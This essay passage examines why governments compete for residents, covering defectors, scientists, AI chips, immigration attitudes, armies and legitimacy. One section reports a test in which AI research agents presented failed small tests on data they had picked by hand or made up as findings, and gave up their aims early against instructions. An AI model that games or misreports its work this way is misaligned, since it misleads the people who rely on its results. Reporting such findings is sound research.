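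The United States fits this pattern poorly. It admitted about 20,000 refugees from the Soviet Union in 1988 and about 61,000 from the former Soviet republics in 1992. Officials had started to reject some Soviet Jews in 1988, but in 1989 Congress made it easier for Soviet Jews and evangelical Christians to qualify as refugees. Both groups had influential supporters among American voters, who still cared about them after their propaganda value had gone.

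Too much else changed at once for 1989 to be a clean test. Once people no longer needed to escape, far more could come, and fewer could claim persecution. War in Yugoslavia sent hundreds of thousands of refugees into the same countries. According to the publisher's description of Scott's *Defectors*, as listed by Indigo, defection "all but disappeared after the Cold War". Someone who may freely leave a country can't defect from it, so this would have happened even if the West had stayed just as welcoming.

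When Poland joined the European Union in 2004, Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets to its citizens at once. Poles were warmly welcomed again, this time because employers wanted their work rather than because their arrival was evidence against communism.

### South Korea's payments to Northerners

The rivalry never ended on the Korean peninsula. South Korea still gives defectors from the North money, housing and training, and it pays them extra for valuable intelligence. In 2017 it raised the maximum reward for such intelligence from 250 million won to 1 billion won, then worth about $860,000. That was more than 140 times the basic cash grant for a single person, which was 7 million won.

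During the Cold War only a few North Koreans arrived each year, and South Korea treated them as heroes. After the famine of the 1990s many more came, most of them poor and with no secrets to offer. In 2005, when more than 1,000 were arriving each year, South Korea cut the basic cash grant and tied more of the money to training and work. It did so while its rivalry with the North continued, which suggests that a rise in arrivals can by itself make a government less welcoming, and that rising numbers probably explain some of the change in Europe after 1989.

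South Korea has reasons besides rivalry to admit North Koreans. Its constitution claims the whole peninsula, so the government regards them as citizens. Arrivals fell from more than 2,900 in 2009 to 236 in 2024, mainly because the North and China made the journey harder, so each new arrival now adds little to the cost. But in 2019, when the South was seeking better relations with the North, it sent back two fishermen suspected of killing 16 shipmates, although they had asked to stay.

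## Recruitment of scientists, and measurements of AI doing research

South Korea pays far more to a defector with valuable intelligence than to an ordinary one, but it needs to buy a secret only once. A scientist can be worth competing for throughout her career, because she keeps producing results and trains others to do the same. The OECD's 2026 report on tax reforms showed that governments still compete for such scientists. In the game model, they are in the strongest position because both their own government (L is high) and another government (E is high) want them.

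### What a rival offer is worth

Suppose a chemist's work is worth $900,000 a year to her own government, after subtracting what she costs it, and would be worth $600,000 to a foreign one. The foreign government could offer her up to $600,000 a year in pay, equipment and tax relief. Her own government could keep her by offering slightly more and still come out nearly $300,000 ahead. Most of her bargaining power comes from the foreign offer, because if no other country wanted her, her government could keep her for much less, even though her work would be worth just as much.

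Few workers get serious offers from foreign governments. If 5,000 of a country's 5 million workers would get them, that is one worker in a thousand. The other 4,995,000 gain from the competition only if their own government responds by improving something they also use.

Scientists' threat to leave might not restrain a government if few of them have foreign offers. Suppose 5,000 scientists have such offers, and the government could persuade them to stay in either of two ways. It could give each of them a private favour worth $200,000 a year, such as a tax break, or it could spend $500 million a year on opening its universities, so that anyone good enough could get a post or a place without connections. The favours would cost $1 billion a year, twice as much as the reform, so the government would reform the universities and everybody's children would benefit. But if only 500 scientists had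 foreign offers, the favours would cost $100 million, and the government would leave the universities as they were.

If a government can satisfy n people either with a favour costing p for each of them or with a reform costing G, the reform is cheaper when n × p is greater than G. Here the two cost the same when n is 2,500. The government should also subtract from G whatever it gains when the reform helps other residents. If better-taught graduates would pay $100 million a year more in tax, the net cost of the reform falls to $400 million, and the break-even number falls to 2,000 scientists. A government that gains nothing from its other residents has nothing to subtract, so more scientists must have foreign offers before it will choose the reform.

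Some benefits are hard to confine to the people a government wants to recruit. A scientist who hopes to start a company needs courts that will enforce her contracts against a minister's cousin, and judges who do this for her will probably do it for a shopkeeper too. A fast visa or a tax break helps only the scientist who gets it, and other taxpayers have to make up for the tax break. Governments can also restrict benefits that look indivisible, for example by letting a physicist read foreign journals while still censoring what her neighbours read, or by setting up a special court for foreign investors.

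Private favours can also weaken voice, because a professor with her own budget and a passport has less reason to join a campaign for better universities. And a government that stops skilled people from leaving, as East Germany did with its doctors, may respond to an offer from abroad by taking away the scientist's right to travel instead of granting favours.

### What AI companies report about their own research

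A scientist's bargaining power depends on how hard she is to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that develop AI models, have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, but none had reached AL5.

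Mint reports that Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March. On either account, the share rose very quickly to 26 per cent. But this figure measures Claude's share of the work, not of the progress, and Anthropic classified the work using its own Slack messages and other internal documents.

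An AI that leads a quarter of the work would not by itself speed up research much. If a project takes 100 days and an AI does 26 of them instantly, the other 74 remain and the project finishes about 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the rest could matter more. If AI makes 90 of the 100 days' work ten times faster, that work takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19. The 10 days of work that AI can't speed up now make up more than half of the project, up from a tenth, so whoever can do that work becomes harder to do without.

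OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress. It also announces that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

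By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure the resources used in research, not its results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total.

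The company's success figures are more informative. Agents became better at most kinds of task between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still chose the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

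### Checking the companies' figures

These are the companies' own figures, and both companies sell the models they are describing. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market. Its employees may sincerely misjudge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have in estimating such effects.

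METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

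Both numbers could be accurate. An engineer who writes code twelve times faster may spend the time she saves waiting for an experiment to finish, or writing code that the company would otherwise have skipped. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

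METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that figure, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks is now about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae also reports that METR thought that estimate might be too high, because the index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025, the period of comparison, may have been unusually slow.

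Other researchers can't easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what was driving the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. METR's estimate is better evidence than a company's claim about itself, but readers have to take more of METR's judgement on trust than they would with a published experiment.

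### Two questions that the agents could not answer

An independent test in 2026 did not use the companies' records. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing for experiments and internet access. The agent could not look up the answers, because the papers were not yet public. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

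They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed approaches close to those the authors had taken. But the agents tested their ideas on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up, then presented the failure of these tests as a finding. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they had instructions to use it.

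The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. But the agents also had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's own software for running agents.

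The test covered only two papers, whose authors had worked for months on questions that the agents had to answer in six days. The models tested are also no longer the best. Anthropic finished training several stronger ones for internal use between July and October, and those models produced the acceleration that METR measured. Still, the test fits what the companies report. OpenAI claims success on well-defined tasks with people directing the work, whereas Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide what would count as an answer. McCandlish, too, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

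### Whether governments would still want scientists

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the work of the company's employees usually changes with experience. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified. Later they receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. If AI takes over this work starting with the most junior tasks, the effect on demand for scientists could depend on how far it gets and how many people can do the work that remains.

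AI could make scientists more valuable by making each of them more productive, in which case economists would call AI and scientists complements. Suppose a physicist can direct one project a year, which is worth $500,000 and needs $300,000 of assistants' time, leaving $200,000. If agents can replace the assistants for $50,000 a project and she can direct four projects at once, her work leaves $1.8 million. Governments would then bid much more for her. But if every physicist does the same and the world has little use for so many results, each project might be worth only $100,000, and her four projects would leave $200,000, the same as her single project did before.

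Alternatively, only a few people might have the judgement that agents lack. Governments could then compete harder for those people, but everyone else who benefits from efforts to keep scientists would be worse off. In the earlier example, a government spent $500 million on reforming its universities because favours for its 5,000 scientists would have cost $1 billion. If AI reduced the number worth keeping to 100, the government could give each of them $2 million a year, ten times as much per person, for $200 million. It would then no longer need to spend the $500 million on universities.

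If agents also learned to choose problems and judge results, demand for scientists could disappear. Scientists would then be in the same position as the surgeon in the game model whose work machines could do everywhere.

A government might still not want her to leave, even if her continued work was worth nothing. If Anthropic is right that an account of its methods would help its rivals, a researcher who moved to a rival could do harm by taking that knowledge with her. This gives a government a reason to restrict her travel, or to pay her to stay until her knowledge is out of date, but no reason to treat people without secrets any better.

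Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October 2026, is some early evidence on how demand is changing. Junior people fell from 27 to 9 per cent of the company's technical hires, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), dates this fall to between January 2025 and June 2026. According to the Russian report, junior people also fell from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff, and the technical teams kept growing but fell from 61 to 56 per cent of all employees because departments such as sales grew faster.

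If those last two changes cover the same period, junior technical staff fell from about 13 to 8 per cent of the whole company while experienced technical staff stayed at about 48 per cent, so the whole decline in technical staff's share was among junior people. This is evidence against a general collapse in demand for researchers and engineers so far. It is weaker evidence about the effects of AI, because the company was growing and reorganising at the same time, and Anthropic does not claim AI was the only cause.

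The study also suggests that human attention has become scarce. Agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, Business Today reports, and the share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could have taken more than half the working week. People who can quickly tell good results from bad should therefore be worth more, at least until AI can do the checking.

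None of this yet shows whether the demand for judgement will be broad or narrow, because junior hiring would fall in either case. The pay and employment of ordinary experienced scientists would be more revealing:

| What to measure | Scientists become more valuable | Only a few keep their value | Demand falls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of the very best | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Pay and hiring of ordinary experienced scientists | Rise | Fall | Fall |
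| Quality of work by agents alone, compared with agents directed by a person | Most trained scientists improve it | Only the best improve it | Nobody improves it |

Pay alone could be a misleading measure, because AI companies that have just raised a lot of money may bid up salaries regardless of what their researchers contribute, and a fall in share prices could lower those salaries without any automation. A direct experiment would be more informative. Researchers could extend the method of Kirgis and colleagues by giving the same unpublished question to agents alone, to agents directed by an ordinary scientist and to agents directed by a leading one, then asking experts to grade the papers without knowing which was which. If the scores were 2, 4 and 5 out of 6, most scientists would still be worth recruiting, while scores of 2, 2 and 5 would mean that only the leading ones were. Repeating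 the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the gaps were closing.

### Competing for chips and power

If research came to depend less on people, governments might compete for AI chips and the electricity to power them. OpenAI already considers computing power a limit on its research and expects that it may matter more as other limits ease. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but progress could still depend heavily on computing power growing at the old rate.

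A country can lead in AI research without leading in model development. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026) ranks China first in research and the United States first in developing notable models. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025. The rankings don't show how much of the difference is due to chips, but they suggest that having the most productive scientists doesn't guarantee a government the best models.

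Chips are easier than scientists to move from one task to another. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August 2026, the computing it gave to one kind of training on them fell by 59.2 per cent within a week. About 85 per cent of the computing Astra lost went to other models. A chemist could not retrain as a rocket engineer that quickly. A government with enough chips therefore worries less about which specialists it might lose, although it still needs some people to run the machines.

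The owner of AI chips, like Adam Smith's owner of capital, can threaten to put the next data centre somewhere else. A government could respond with reforms that benefit everyone, such as impartial courts and a reliable electricity supply. But the rule for scientists applies to companies too, and if only a handful of them matter, a tax exemption for each is likely to be cheaper than those reforms.

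Competition for electricity could also make residents less welcome. Suppose each resident uses an average of one kilowatt, including her share of what shops and offices use, and a data centre would pay $1,500 a year in tax for every kilowatt it could get. If the country can't generate any more, each departure frees enough power to raise another $1,500 a year. A resident who paid $12,000 in tax and cost $9,000 in services would then be worth $1,500 a year, instead of $3,000, to a government that cared only about money. The government would still want her to stay. If she paid $10,000, it would be $500 better off without her, even though she paid more than her services cost. Electricity would be like the beach in Tiebout's example, except that residents would be sharing it with machines. Another power station would remove the conflict, as long as the government let residents have some of the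 power.

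## Experiments and history on wanting people who bring no revenue

A woman whose taxes no longer cover her services can still leave if another country wants her for some reason other than money. If none does, E in the game model falls to zero or below, and her threat to leave is empty. In democracies, whether a country wants her depends partly on voters, and political scientists have tested whom voters would admit.

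### Whom voters would let in

Asking people directly what they think of unemployed immigrants works badly because some hide their views and others may be picturing someone who also speaks no English. In a conjoint experiment, respondents instead compare invented applicants whose characteristics a computer has assigned at random, so those who plan to work and those who don't are alike, on average, in everything else. If respondents choose 60 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second, planning to work raises an applicant's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points.

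Hainmueller and Hopkins (2015), in *The Hidden American Immigration Consensus*, showed 1,407 American citizens five pairs of would-be immigrants each and asked which of each pair they would admit. The applicants varied in nine ways, including education, job and country of origin. Having no plans to work mattered most, making an applicant 26.9 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one with an American job contract and 15.1 points less likely than one who would look for work on arrival. A college degree added 19.5 points compared with no schooling. Fleeing persecution added only 5.9 points compared with joining relatives.

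Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, as did rich and poor respondents. Richer respondents would pay more of the cost of supporting someone who didn't work, but they were no harder on such applicants. Hainmueller and Hopkins conclude that people were judging what an immigrant would do for the country, or whether he shared the American belief that people should work. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference would matter if machines did most of the work. Voters who didn't work themselves could hardly object to a newcomer's idleness, but they could still object to sharing their benefits with him.

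Danger mattered much more when the applicants were asylum seekers. Bansak, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2016), in *How Economic, Humanitarian, and Religious Concerns Shape European Attitudes toward Asylum-Seekers*, asked 18,000 voters in fifteen European countries to judge 180,000 invented applicants. Fear of persecution raised the chance of acceptance by about 15 percentage points compared with seeking better economic opportunities, and having survived torture raised it by about 11. Former doctors were about 13 points more likely to be accepted than applicants who had been unemployed, and former cleaners or farmers were 5 or 6 points more likely. Muslims were about 11 points less likely to be accepted than otherwise similar Christians.

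Bansak and colleagues found that these effects hardly depended on one another, so they can be roughly added. An unemployed torture victim fleeing persecution gains 26 points and a doctor looking for a better living gains 13, so voters would on average prefer the torture victim. In a German survey, Hager and Veit (2019, *Attitudes Toward Asylum Seekers*) found that economic considerations mattered only for people who had come for economic reasons. Respondents welcomed political refugees almost unconditionally.

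This helps people whose governments persecute them much more than people whose governments neglect them. Someone who leaves because her government has closed the local hospital and stopped her allowance is unemployed and looking for a better life, the combination that Europeans in these experiments liked least. A government that chose neglect over expulsion would therefore make it harder for its residents to find another country that would accept them.

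### From attitudes to admission

Respondents give up nothing by choosing an applicant in a survey. The American experiment can't show how many immigrants people want, because respondents had to pick someone in every comparison. The European respondents could reject everyone, but only 9 per cent did, and on average they accepted 45 per cent of applicants. The Immigration Policy Lab's *European Support for (Some) Asylum Seekers Proves Surprisingly Durable* reports that support held steady or rose after millions of Ukrainians arrived.

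Policy can still differ from opinion. All fifteen countries have signed the 1951 Refugee Convention, which obliges them to protect persecuted people whatever their job or religion. Governments also have to deal with other governments, as the European Union's treatment of Ukrainian men shows. Ukrainians were among the most acceptable applicants in the 2016 experiment, though nationality made little difference. Yet when EU countries agreed in July 2026 to extend temporary protection for Ukrainians until March 2028, they excluded new applicants whom Ukraine forbids to leave because of their military duties. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to extend temporary protection for Ukrainians* reports that those excluded are mainly men aged 23 to 60, and that applicants would have to show an exit stamp or proof of exemption.

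The EU's migration commissioner said that Ukraine had asked for this. A spokesperson later said, more cautiously, that it came out of constant consultation, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU to restrict protections for Ukrainian men*. The men can still apply for ordinary asylum, and the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner insisted that states must assess each case, since military service can itself be a reason someone needs protection. Men already under the scheme, about 1.2 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU extends right to stay for Ukrainians, excludes military-age men* (2026), keep their status.

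Many of the excluded men could have worked and paid tax in the EU. The EU restricted their admission because it supported Ukraine in the war and Ukraine needed soldiers. In the game model, a government that valued its residents highly got other governments to lower E.

### When governments needed mass armies

Governments have not always needed mass armies. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In wartime, these countries had an average of 1.8 per cent of their population under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth and 1.7 per cent in the nineteenth. The figure doubled to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth. The average wartime force grew from about 95,000 to 2.8 million.

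Onorato and colleagues attribute the change mainly to railways. An army without them had to haul its food by wagon or take it from the surrounding farms, so a force of millions would soon have starved. They compare each country with itself over time, and find that wartime mobilisation rose by about 2 per cent of the population after 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war. It fell by a similar amount after 1970, as guided missiles allowed armies to hit distant targets with fewer men. The evidence for the fall is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970. Nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war may also have contributed.

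This limits the earlier argument that governments gave people schools and rights partly because they needed soldiers. Rulers needed some soldiers in every century, but needed a large share of the population as soldiers for only about a hundred years. Before that, a government with money could hire foreigners. Foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century and more than four-fifths of the Swedish side in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War.

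How a government recruits soldiers also matters. A government that relies on conscription has a reason to close the border, because it needs people to be present but not willing, while one that relies on volunteers has to offer them something. Russia, which gets much of its budget from oil and gas, has paid very large bonuses to men who enlist to fight in Ukraine. In 2024 the city of Moscow offered 1.9 million roubles, then about $22,000. The poor men who took such offers had paid little tax, yet the state badly wanted them. The bonuses compensated them for risking their lives but did not bring their neighbours better government.

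Even a government whose army relies on volunteers may want to keep track of its men. Under a German law that took effect in January 2026, men of military age needed permission to spend more than three months abroad. *German men need military permit for extended stays abroad* (Mazumdaru, 2026) quotes officials who said that they would generally have to grant permission and that there was no penalty for leaving without it. According to *В Германии приостановили действие правила о разрешении на выезд* (Гордеев, 2026), the defence ministry had suspended the rule by April.

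### Machines as soldiers and police

Ukraine is the best place to see whether machines reduce a government's need for soldiers, because it is short of men and uses robots heavily. KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* (2026) reports that monthly missions by ground robots rose from fewer than 3,000 to more than 9,000 in five months. By August the number had passed 25,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The robots carry supplies to exposed positions, bring back the wounded and sometimes fight. One corps commander expects them to take over up to a third of the infantry's forward roles.

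These figures count trips, and a robot's trip doesn't necessarily reduce the number of soldiers needed. In late 2025 a robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position alone for 45 days, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Kirichenko (2026) describes the episode in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* and argues that drones can't replace infantry. The Ukrainian government's conduct supports him, since it still forbade most men of fighting age to leave during the summer when robot missions reached 25,000 a month. So far, robots seem to have made soldiers safer, but Ukraine still needs them.

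A government needs fewer people to control its own population than to fight a major war, but those people must be willing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and that most governments depend on people paying taxes and obeying laws without constant coercion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a human operator may refuse an unethical order, a limit that autonomous weapons would remove. When soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, they protect everyone in it, including people who pay no tax.

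Automation could weaken this protection long before it replaced every officer. Suppose a ruler keeps 200,000 police and soldiers loyal by paying each an extra $20,000 a year, or $4 billion in total. If machines let him manage with 10,000, he could pay each an extra $100,000, or $1 billion in total. He would save $3 billion a year, be safer from mutiny, and no longer need to worry about what the relatives of the other 190,000 thought of him.

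*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that autonomous AI would endanger authoritarian rulers. Laws work partly by threatening punishment, which doesn't deter an AI system. A ruler might therefore acquire machines he couldn't control just as he faced a growing number of redundant and angry citizens. This is a real risk for a ruler who gives machines broad discretion, but he could avoid much of it by using simpler ones, such as drones that a few trusted people steer remotely.

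### Settlers and babies

In the eighteenth century, many rulers also wanted more people because they regarded a large population as a source and a sign of power. Frederick the Great of Prussia settled roughly 300,000 newcomers during his reign, some on marshes he had drained. In 1763 Catherine the Great of Russia offered foreigners land, religious freedom, exemption from conscription and up to thirty years without tax. About 30,000 people, mostly Germans, had come by the end of the decade.

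These people benefited from being able to choose where they lived, as the theory of exit predicts, and they brought in no taxes for years. But both rulers expected settlers to make empty land productive, so their schemes are only weak evidence that a ruler would want people who would never produce anything.

The schemes are better evidence of how selective such generosity can be. Catherine offered freedoms to foreigners because she had to attract them, but roughly half of her own subjects were serfs, who could not lawfully leave their landlords' estates. In 1783 she tied peasants in much of Ukraine to the land as well. The settlers later lost their exemption from military service when Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, and many of their descendants left for the Americas.

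Governments that want more people today mostly try to raise the birth rate. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary exempted mothers of four from income tax for life while opposing most immigration. The girl in the earlier example cost the government $240,000 by age 20, so a government that preferred her birth to admitting a 20-year-old immigrant with the same prospects would give up that sum, before interest. It might do so because it expected immigrants to earn less; if not, it must put a high value on children who belong to the nation.

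That value would remain after automation if the aim was to preserve a people or a language. But many governments want babies because they expect a shortage of workers to support pensioners, and machines could replace the missing workers. China limited most families to one child for more than three decades, until 2015, and now pays parents to have more. It changed its policy as its workforce aged, and could change it again if it no longer needed a workforce.

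Romania shows how badly a government can treat people while wanting more of them. In 1966 its Communist rulers banned most abortions, and births nearly doubled the next year. Thousands of women died from illegal abortions before the ban ended in 1989. During the same years the government let more than 200,000 ethnic Germans leave in return for payments from West Germany, so it evidently didn't count everyone who lived in Romania as part of the nation it wanted to enlarge.

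### Approval at home and abroad

A ruler may also want residents because their presence helps to justify his rule. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski argues that autocracies survive by repression, by buying off important people, and by persuading people that the government has a right to rule (legitimation). Christian von Soest and Julia Grauvogel have sorted the claims autocracies make to this right. Some point to prosperity and order, some to elections, and others to an ideology, a founding struggle or an exceptional leader.

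Emigration undermines some of these claims more than others. A government that promises prosperity looks foolish when its nurses leave to earn more abroad. But a government that claims to defend the nation against enemies can call the same nurses traitors, and their departure may even seem to prove it right. During the Mariel boatlift, Castro called the people leaving scum. In March 2022, as tens of thousands of Russians fled after the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said that society would spit out its traitors and be stronger for it. His approval rating in polls by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, rose from 71 per cent in February to 83 per cent in March.

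The departures probably didn't cause that rise, since leaders often gain support at the start of a war. Some Russians may also have been afraid to answer honestly, and the poll didn't include those who had left. But nothing in the poll suggests that the exodus hurt Putin at home. The clearest contrary case is East Germany in 1989, when the sight of so many people leaving helped prompt others to protest.

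How much departures hurt a government's standing abroad depends on whether others are tracking them. Both sides did so during the Cold War, and President Kennedy told a Berlin crowd in 1963 that democracies "have never had to put a wall up to keep our people in". Without such a rivalry, a few famous exiles may embarrass a government more than a million unknown ones.

Machines are poor substitutes for people here. AI systems could write any number of messages praising a ruler, but he could not learn from them whether he was popular. Such messages might still be enough for a ruler who cared only about appearances.

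### Keeping people without pleasing them

Any of these motives can make a government want to keep a resident who brings in no revenue, but none guarantees that the government will treat her well. Suppose a ruler values each resident at $3,000 a year because a large population impresses his neighbours. He could persuade people to stay by spending another $2,000 a year on each, or he could guard the border for $300 a head. If he cares only about the size of the population, he will guard the border, because people who cannot leave still add to it.

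Automated surveillance might cut the cost of guarding the border to $30 a head. Machines could therefore make it easier to keep residents from leaving, even if those machines couldn't do what the ruler wanted the residents for.

Force works less well when a government needs people to be willing. A government can make a conscript march, but a technician who resents it can quietly do a great deal of damage. Forcing people to stay also doesn't help a ruler show that they are content, because their staying proves nothing if they can't leave. An open border gives him better evidence, but only if people have somewhere else to go.
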